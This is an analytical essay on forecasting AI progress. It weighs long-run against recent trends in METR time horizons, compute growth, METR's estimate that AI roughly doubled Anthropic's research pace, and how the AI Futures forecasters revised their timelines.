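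Reasoning models may have brought a one-off gain, after which the old ratio returns. Alternatively, each doubling of compute may now add more to the horizon than it used to. A third possibility is that the extra growth comes from something other than compute, such as AI-assisted research, and would continue even if compute growth slowed. These explanations fit the past equally well but imply very different forecasts if compute growth changes. The table applies them to the running example, assuming that compute growth halves immediately.

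| Explanation of the speedup | Doublings a year after compute growth halves | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain, now over | 0.93 | March 2031 |
| Each doubling of compute adds more | 2.06 | April 2028 |
| Extra growth unrelated to compute, which continues | 3.19 | June 2027 |

The first row halves METR's long-run rate, and the second halves its recent rate. The third halves only the long-run part of the recent rate and keeps all of the extra growth. Forecasters who use an input model therefore still have to choose between the long-run and recent trends, but the choice depends on what caused the extra growth, which evidence from inside the companies can help answer.

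### Compute has two growth rates too

Compute growth has also varied from year to year, but its recent rate is slower. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year. If developers' research compute had followed chip sales exactly, the proportional rule would have predicted a slowdown from horizons doubling every five months to doubling every ten, but capability growth sped up instead.

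A delay could explain some of the mismatch. Chips sold in 2023 took time to install and then ran for years, so the surge in sales may have powered the experiments behind the models of 2024 and 2025. Developers may also have put a growing share of the world's chips into research. Neither explanation works for long, because the effect of a delay wears off and a share can't exceed 100%. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If a company's computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would grow by 60% a year. Starting with a tenth of the world's AI chips, it would need all of them within five years.

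The compute used to train individual models has followed another trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run, and the biggest runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2025. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that set capability records, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many were far below that level, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

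This is consistent with the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which most compute goes to experiments and the results reach users as better algorithms. It also means that a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed recent progress. Total research compute is the better input, but companies rarely disclose it, so forecasters have to use chip sales and spending as proxies.

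### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better algorithms could also come from faster research, and by late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of that research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed account of the numbers:

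| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace on Anthropic's internal index since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |
| METR's overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
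| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Substantially uncertain |

The 1.5-to-2.8 interval covers only statistical error in one index, while the 1.3-to-3 range is a judgement about all the evidence, though people often quote them interchangeably. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz give the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. Either way, all or nearly all of it falls after the April 2024 break in the ECI, so METR compared the new pace with a period that was already fast by historical standards.

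The running example shows how much this matters if horizons follow the index. The baseline roughly matches METR's fit to models since 2024, in which horizons double every 88.6 days.

| Pace relative to the recent trend | Date for 167 hours | Date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| 1.4 times | October 2026 | May 2027 |
| 1.9 times | July 2026 | December 2026 |

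Nobody can check the dates that have passed, because both targets are far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. The dates would also apply to a company's best internal model, which the public may not see for months. Seth Lifland (2026) pointed out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's own index in December 2026, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model.

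The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check the index but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the research speedup below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

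### Other explanations for the faster pace

The speedup could be a jump instead of a steeper slope. Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, scored unusually well when it arrived in 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old pace, but says METR's data on internal models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well. Growth would still have accelerated, but by less than METR's factor of 1.9.

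nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which seems to settle the matter but doesn't quite, since early growth in reinforcement learning barely changes total training compute. METR did see how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it may have ruled this out, but readers of the public report can't tell.

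Pre-training loss is a partial check because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. 机器之心 describes a large drop in loss and a clear jump in capability for Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026. Something other than reinforcement learning must have caused the drop in loss, but a bigger model could have done so without AI-assisted research.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. Lorica (2026) lists these limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still finds the central result significant. That seems fair if the claim is only that a speedup exists, but the size of AI's contribution is much less certain.

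### From doubled progress to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra argues that if AI-assisted research did double the pace at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

1. **From capability to algorithms.** Researchers improve algorithms, but effective compute also grows because companies buy more chips. If chips contribute at the old pace, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
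2. **From algorithms to labour.** Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. **From starting the faster pace to keeping it.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need more help than at the start, so she settles on roughly 10 times.

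The first two steps reduce to a formula. If algorithms normally account for a share s of the growth in effective compute and AI multiplies research labour by U, then

speedup in capability = 1 − s + s × √U

The table uses values of s of one half and two thirds, which correspond to Cotra's 3 and 2.5.

| Gain in research labour | Speedup if s = 1/2 | Speedup if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.3 |
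| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Cotra defines a tenfold gain as every researcher getting ten days' work done each day, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate. As support, she cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their gain from internal models at about 12 times.

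Estimates from earlier in 2026 were much lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. They reported a median threefold speedup, but METR expects changes in speed to overstate changes in value. Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Anthropic later suggested a fourfold gain from Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a gain of that size, in Cotra's sense, very unlikely.

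A twofold gain speeds up capability by only 20 to 30%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So either AI's help grew greatly between spring and autumn, people overestimated it in autumn, or something else caused more of the speedup than METR thinks. The 12-fold figure only weakly supports the tenfold one, because people judge their own productivity poorly and Anthropic's staff had no comparison group.

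### Why the gain has to keep growing

A one-time gain in research labour raises the growth rate only temporarily. In the equation for algorithmic progress, faster progress makes A larger, and a larger A slows progress again. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. To sustain a faster pace with the same growth in chips, effective labour has to keep growing faster than it did before. Human hiring can't do that, so the help from AI has to keep increasing.

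The appendix by Whitfill and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how fast. With human labour L included,

g_A = (λ/β) × ((1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L)

where α is the weight on labour, about 0.67 at OpenAI by the estimate they use, and OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, holding twice the old pace of capability growth would require effective labour to grow about 45-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold.

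That requirement is far larger than Cotra's tenfold gain after months of faster progress. The estimates of α and λ/β are rough, and the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than they imply. But if they are roughly right, a doubled pace will fade unless AI's contribution keeps multiplying.

### Whether the gains compound

AI's contribution could keep multiplying, because better AI does better research. Suppose AI does almost all the research, and each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the research labour it supplies by a fixed factor. Adding this to the appendix's equation gives the pace at which capability growth would eventually settle, relative to the old pace with human researchers and compute growing fourfold a year:

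| Labour gained from each tenfold rise in effective compute | Pace if compute grows 4-fold a year | Pace if compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None from AI, staff grow 1.6-fold a year | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 8-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 16-fold | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| More than 37-fold | Keeps accelerating | Keeps accelerating |

In most rows, feedback from AI raises the growth rate, which then levels off. Above the 37-fold threshold, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. AI-assisted research makes compute more important in the cases where the growth rate levels off, since slower compute growth cuts the pace in the third row from 2.0 to 1.3. No one has measured the factor in the first column.

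Cotra considers it a reasonable default that researchers will speed up more and more as AI improves. A naive extrapolation of that process gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions on its own. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, Benjamin Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps automate nearly all of it by the end of that year.

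OpenAI's evidence points more towards bottlenecks. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as lines of code. In November, OpenAI published more data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that researchers' use of agents had risen about 900% since July and that lines of code had followed a similar curve, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

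A compute bottleneck would produce that pattern, because agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes but the experiment still needs chips. The data don't prove there is a bottleneck, since researchers might be running larger or better-chosen experiments, and the count doesn't measure how much they learn from each one. Grendel1209 also argues that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that OpenAI should have had a similar speedup if AI had really doubled the pace at Anthropic. METR's lower figure of 1.4 times across all developers fits that objection. But METR suggests the figure may instead be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

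Judgement could be a second bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but well behind them at choosing goals. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports similarly uneven results for OpenAI's agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and passed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. If people still have to do part of the work, that part limits the overall speedup. For example, if AI made 90% of a researcher's work instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, the researcher would be ten times as fast, and no improvement in the automated part could raise that further.

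This kind of limit can disappear quickly once AI learns the missing skill, so it is little reason to rule out a burst of much faster growth. Chips are a firmer constraint, because factories take years to build and supply is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. A forecaster therefore has reason to allow for a pace well above the recent trend over the next year or so and to tie later growth to the supply of compute. There is also reason to keep some probability on the last row of the table. Applying METR's 1.9 to the whole forecast period would mean assuming, from one company's index over one year, that AI's contribution to research will keep multiplying for years.

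## Checking forecasts and revising the weights

A forecaster who splits the weight between the long-run and recent trends should revise the split as new measurements arrive. The size of the revision depends on how much better one trend predicted the result than the other did. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the weight on the recent trend divided by the weight on the long-run trend. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the measured result if the recent trend holds, divided by its probability if the long-run trend holds. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

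This only works if the forecaster writes down both predictions before seeing the result, along with the starting model, the version of the test and a rule for which model counts. The rule matters because METR doesn't measure every release. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. "The longest horizon METR has published by 31 December" is a rule anyone can check. The forecaster should also decide in advance what to do if METR publishes nothing.

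### One new measurement

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 76 days after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5.3 hours. The long-run trend predicted a horizon of 7.0 hours for Opus 4.6, and the recent trend predicted 9.7. METR measured it at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66.

If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood ratio is

exp(((m − p_L)² − (m − p_R)²) / (2s²))

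where m is the measured horizon, p_L and p_R are the long-run and recent predictions, all as base-2 logarithms, and s is the standard deviation of the measurement error in doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so s is about 0.93. The long-run prediction missed by 0.78 doublings and the recent one by 0.31, which gives a ratio of 1.35. Weights of 50:50 move to about 57:43.

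That change is small, even though the result beat both predictions, because after 76 days the two trends are less than half a doubling apart and the measurement error is twice that gap. After a year they are 2.3 doublings apart. With the same error, a result exactly on the recent trend's prediction would give a ratio of about 20 in that trend's favor, enough to move the weights from 50:50 to 95:5. If individual models also scatter around their trend by half a doubling, the ratio drops to 10.

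The small shift also depends on how the forecaster reads the measurement. Aigazine reported METR's first figure for Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, before METR corrected a statistical setting in March. The table shows how each version of the result changes weights of 50:50.

| Reading of Opus 4.6 | Likelihood ratio | New weights, recent : long-run |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5 hours (6 to 98), as first published | 1.44 | 59:41 |
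| 12 hours (5.3 to 66), corrected | 1.35 | 57:43 |
| 12 hours, with the error taken from the lower half of the interval | 2.0 | 67:33 |
| 7 h 38 min, adjusted for noisy human times | 0.94 | 49:51 |
| 7 h 11 min, private tasks only | 0.90 | 47:53 |

The third row is a reasonable alternative to the second, because the interval is lopsided and both predictions lie below the measured value. In the last two rows, the error stays at 0.93 and the result becomes very slight evidence for the long-run trend, so a forecaster who had moved to 80:20 because of Opus 4.6 would have been reacting to a few tasks. On one public machine learning task, METR found that Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

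A likelihood ratio can mislead when both predictions are poor. A measurement of 60 hours in February would have strongly favoured the recent trend over the long-run trend, even though 60 hours is more than two and a half doublings above the recent trend's prediction. The forecaster can guard against this by including other possibilities from the start, such as the middle rate fitted to models since 2023 and a path where growth keeps speeding up.

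### Errors that models share

The calculation so far treats Opus 4.5's horizon as exact. It has its own error, with a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings, and what matters for growth is the error in the difference between the two models:

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρ × s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the errors for the two models, and ρ is the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, the ratio for Opus 4.6 falls to 1.25. If ρ is 0.8, most of the error cancels and the ratio rises to 2.1, which gives weights of 68:32.

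The errors must be correlated to some degree, since both models attempted the same tasks and METR compared them with the same human times. ErnestScribbler found that growth rates hold steady while horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, which is an example of a shared error cancelling out. But ρ can't be calculated from the published intervals, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Someone with the raw data could estimate it by drawing thousands of random sets of tasks and calculating both models' horizons from each set.

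Shared errors help when comparing an old model with a new one, and hurt when counting several new models as separate evidence. Suppose three companies release models in the same month and each scores 12 hours. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.35³, or about 2.5. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, though, the three results are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / 2.6 ≈ 1.15

independent measurements, and the combined ratio is 1.4. Most of what a forecaster learns from three models on one test, she learns from the first.

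### Four forecasts and their results so far

Several people wrote down forecasts of time horizons in 2025 and early 2026 that can now be compared with results.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025 | Doublings every 170 days or so, reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028 | Ahead of this path by February |
| Poll of METR staff, late 2025 | By the end of 2026, a 68% chance of passing 16 hours and 29% of passing 32 | The 2026 suite can't measure either reliably |
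| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 as 20th and 80th percentiles | 12 hours by February; she raised her guess to over 100 in March |
| A LessWrong post, January 2026 | A slowdown in 2026, with seven-month doublings again by 2027 | No slowdown visible in the ECI by August |

Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible. When GPT-5 reached only about two hours and 17 minutes, he concluded that the faster growth of early 2025 might have been a one-time jump from OpenAI's o3. He cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Starting from GPT-5, his 170-day doubling time gives a horizon of 4.8 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, well short of the 12 hours that model reached.

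Much of that miss comes from the change in METR's test. GPT-5's measured horizon is 55% longer on the revised tasks, and the same growth rate from that starting point gives a forecast of 7.4 hours. The remaining gap of 0.7 doublings is smaller than the measurement error for Opus 4.6. His growth rate was probably too slow, but this result alone doesn't establish that. The forecast shows the danger of treating a few slow months as a return to the old trend.

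The METR poll had ten or twelve respondents per question, and its answers imply a median slightly above 20 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the respondents expected a doubling about every 140 days, a rate between the two trends. The starting point was the weaker part of the forecast, because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR later measured its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. From there, the same growth rate reaches 35 hours by the end of 2026. Published horizons lag behind releases by weeks, so a forecaster can add the growth expected since the last measured model.

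The respondents also gave about a 40% chance that nobody would be able to settle the questions, mainly because METR lacked tasks longer than eight hours. METR's warning in May showed that this problem had arisen. The longer tasks METR added in November may still settle the questions if its new measure counts as close enough to the old one.

Cotra made the largest revision of the four. Her January forecast implied about 6.5 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, and the measured value was 0.93 doublings higher. She then raised her forecast from 24 hours to 100, a change of two doublings. Just under half of that change comes from using the new measurement as the starting point, and the rest comes from assuming a doubling every 107 days instead of every 174. One measurement that far above the forecast doesn't fully justify either change.

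She had other reasons, however. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and she pointed to AI agents that had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. These projects weren't part of METR's tests, so they didn't share the tests' errors, but they were unusually well specified. The revision also looks large because her original range was too narrow.

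The LessWrong forecast of a slowdown is hard to score because the horizons calculated earlier for the end of 2026, 41 hours with a smooth slowdown and 74 hours without one, are so close. Even a result exactly on one of them would favour that scenario by only 1.5 to 1. The ECI gives better evidence, and its nearly straight line through August counts against a slowdown that began early in the year.

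The same post contains a forecast that missed. Its author thought AI companies might roughly double the speed of their research once horizons reached about six months, which he expected in early 2028 if fast growth continued. More than a year before that date, METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Either horizons had grown faster than the public record showed, or AI can speed up research at shorter horizons than he assumed. The first explanation would be a reason to change the weight on each trend, while the second concerns how to convert horizons into effects.

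### How the AI Futures forecasters revised

The group behind AI 2027 has published its forecast revisions and the reasons for them, so outsiders can check whether each change was in proportion to the evidence. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence |
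|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Time horizons |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Revised METR tasks and new models |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speedup, revenue and time horizons |
| November 2026 | A harder milestone expected in 2027 | The same | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

#### April: a faster doubling time

AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. The group said it did this because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, the new models had kept to that trend, and it had analysed the existing data further.

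As a mixture of METR's long-run and recent growth rates on the original tasks, 5.5 months puts 21% of the weight on the recent rate. The same weight gives 5.1 months with the rates from the revised tasks. With those revised rates, Lifland's 4.5 months requires a weight of 36%, and raising the weight from 21% to 36% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2. Kokotajlo's 4 months requires 50%, which takes a ratio of nearly 4. The Opus 4.6 result supplied a ratio between 1.35 and 2, and the other new models added little because of shared errors. Lifland's revision was therefore about the right size, while Kokotajlo's was somewhat larger than the measurements supported. Both still expected slower growth than the recent fit.

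Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was impressed by Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, a large part of his total change. A reader who saw only the medians might have attributed the whole change to faster progress.

#### August: new measures

By August the group had lost confidence in time horizons as its main guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two measures, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Uplift became their favourite. Their simplest version assumes that U − 1, the part of uplift U above no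 effect, grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = D × log2((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time D of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

An uplift target is easier to agree on than a time-horizon target, but current uplift is much harder to measure. Anthropic staff surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, figures METR itself thought were too low. With the other inputs fixed, a starting uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029. The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Adjusting for the unusually strong Claude Mythos Preview lengthened the doubling time to 3.5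 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

The revenue fit gives a tenfold increase for every 15 ECI points. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but the median forecast was for this to slow to five- to sevenfold. Revenue is easy to check and isn't limited by a test suite, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

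Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Because he chose the inputs to all three methods, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results first.

It also checked progress against the AI 2027 scenario itself. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. On time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of their model, but 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. By August the overall figure was 70 to 90%. This check is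 useful because it covers many measures at once, but changing the averaging method changed the result as much as six months of new data did.

#### November: a result the model thought unlikely

The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

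Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human ones with no AI. Kokotajlo's previous median was the end of 2028. Lifland's forecast moved more than two years earlier, since his August median for even the easier milestone was January 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

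One of their methods kept only the simulation runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup in November. Among those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. This method treats METR's estimate as exact. To see how much that matters, suppose the model gives a 4% chance to a speedup of at least 1.7.

| How much likelier METR's finding is if the speedup is that large | Probability of a speedup that large |
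|---|---|
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 45% |
| 100 times | 81% |

METR's wide range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3 times the old one, suggests a ratio well below 100, though the redactions prevent outsiders from confirming this. Still, the 4% came from a model that its makers didn't fully trust. Observing a result that was very unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model, which is a good reason to revise the weights more than the table suggests.

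Lifland and colleagues used other methods alongside the filtered runs. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because runs that meet this requirement grow more slowly than is typical of the first set. Extending the recent pace in a straight line predicted a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extrapolating staff estimates of their own speedup predicted one by mid-2028. A weakness is that most of these methods draw on evidence from Anthropic in a single year.

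#### Whether the revisions chased the data

The group moved its dates later in 2025, then earlier three times in a row in 2026. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters reacted too little each time, since revisions made by reacting to noise tend to reverse. But three revisions are too few to show a pattern.

Anyone who records probabilities can use a better test. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of p, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. For a starting probability of 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A swing from 30% to 70% adds 0.16 to the total, so a forecaster who makes several such swings is probably overreacting. The group archives its forecasts, which makes this check possible later.

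On present evidence, the April and August revisions were mostly proportionate. A large revision was justified in November, but Lifland's shift of more than two years relies heavily on one assessment that readers can't examine.

### Signs that should move the weights

Forecasters can choose the evidence they will watch before it arrives.

| Evidence | Towards the recent trend or faster | Towards the long-run trend |
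|---|---|---|
| Horizons of models released in late November 2026, on tasks long enough to measure them | Near 93 hours | Near 19 hours |
| Best ECI score | Keeps rising by about 14 points a year | Slows to about 8 points a year |
| Pace at companies other than Anthropic | Speeds up in the same way | Stays at the old rate |
| Experiments per researcher | Rise along with the use of AI agents | Stay flat while the amount of code grows |
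| Reinforcement learning near its share of the budget | Progress continues at the same pace | Progress slows as the share stops growing |
| Help from each new model on a fixed research task | As large as the last model's, or larger | Shrinks with each generation |

The ECI will probably show soonest and most clearly which growth rate is right. If scores scatter around the trend by three points, which is a guess, actual growth of 14 points a year would favor that rate over 8 points a year by a likelihood ratio of 1.6 after six months and 7 after a year. Evidence about inputs, such as experiments or spending on reinforcement learning, takes longer to interpret but can reveal a change before it appears in scores.

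Forecasters should treat horizons on real work separately from horizons on METR's tasks. If the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and work inside companies keeps widening, they should lower the growth rate for real work without changing the weights for METR's tasks.

A single record-breaking model should change the weights only a little. A higher staff estimate of productivity should change them even less, unless someone has tested the estimate against measured output.

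### After a benchmark saturates

When models solve nearly everything in a test suite, a measured horizon becomes a lower bound. The forecaster can still use it by comparing the probability of a result above that bound under each trend. Suppose a model released 160 days after Opus 4.5 scores above 16 hours. The long-run trend predicts 9.4 hours on that date, and the recent trend predicts 18.6. With an error of 0.93 doublings, the probability of such a result is 20% on the long-run trend and 59% on the recent one. The result therefore favors the recent trend by a factor of 2.9, more than Opus 4.6's exact measurement did.

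The same result becomes weaker evidence over time. A year after Opus 4.5, both trends predict more than 16 hours, and the ratio falls to 1.6. Eventually every new model passes the limit whichever trend is right, so passing it should no longer change the weights.

Adding longer tasks makes time horizons measurable again for a while. METR should also run several older models on the new tasks, so that forecasters can separate growth from a change of scale. The 55% rise in GPT-5's horizon showed why this is needed. But Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and Cotra doubts that horizons will keep their meaning beyond several weeks of work. Most month-long software projects can be divided among several people. If AI agents can divide them too, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make steady progress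 on projects of any length. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring how long a large team of people would take instead.

Evaluators have begun to use other kinds of evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic answered, an interview with a researcher, and an optimisation task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. This evidence supports a comparison between the two models but doesn't provide a growth rate.

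METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. Repeating the task with each new model would show whether these gains are growing, and random assignment avoids relying on people to judge their own productivity. However, the pilot covers only one task, which suits AI well, and gains on it will shrink once the script can't be made much faster.

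Grading real work is slower but broader. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on the ECI. A forecaster can carry the old trend forward but should widen the forecast's range until at least two generations of models have been scored on the same replacement test.
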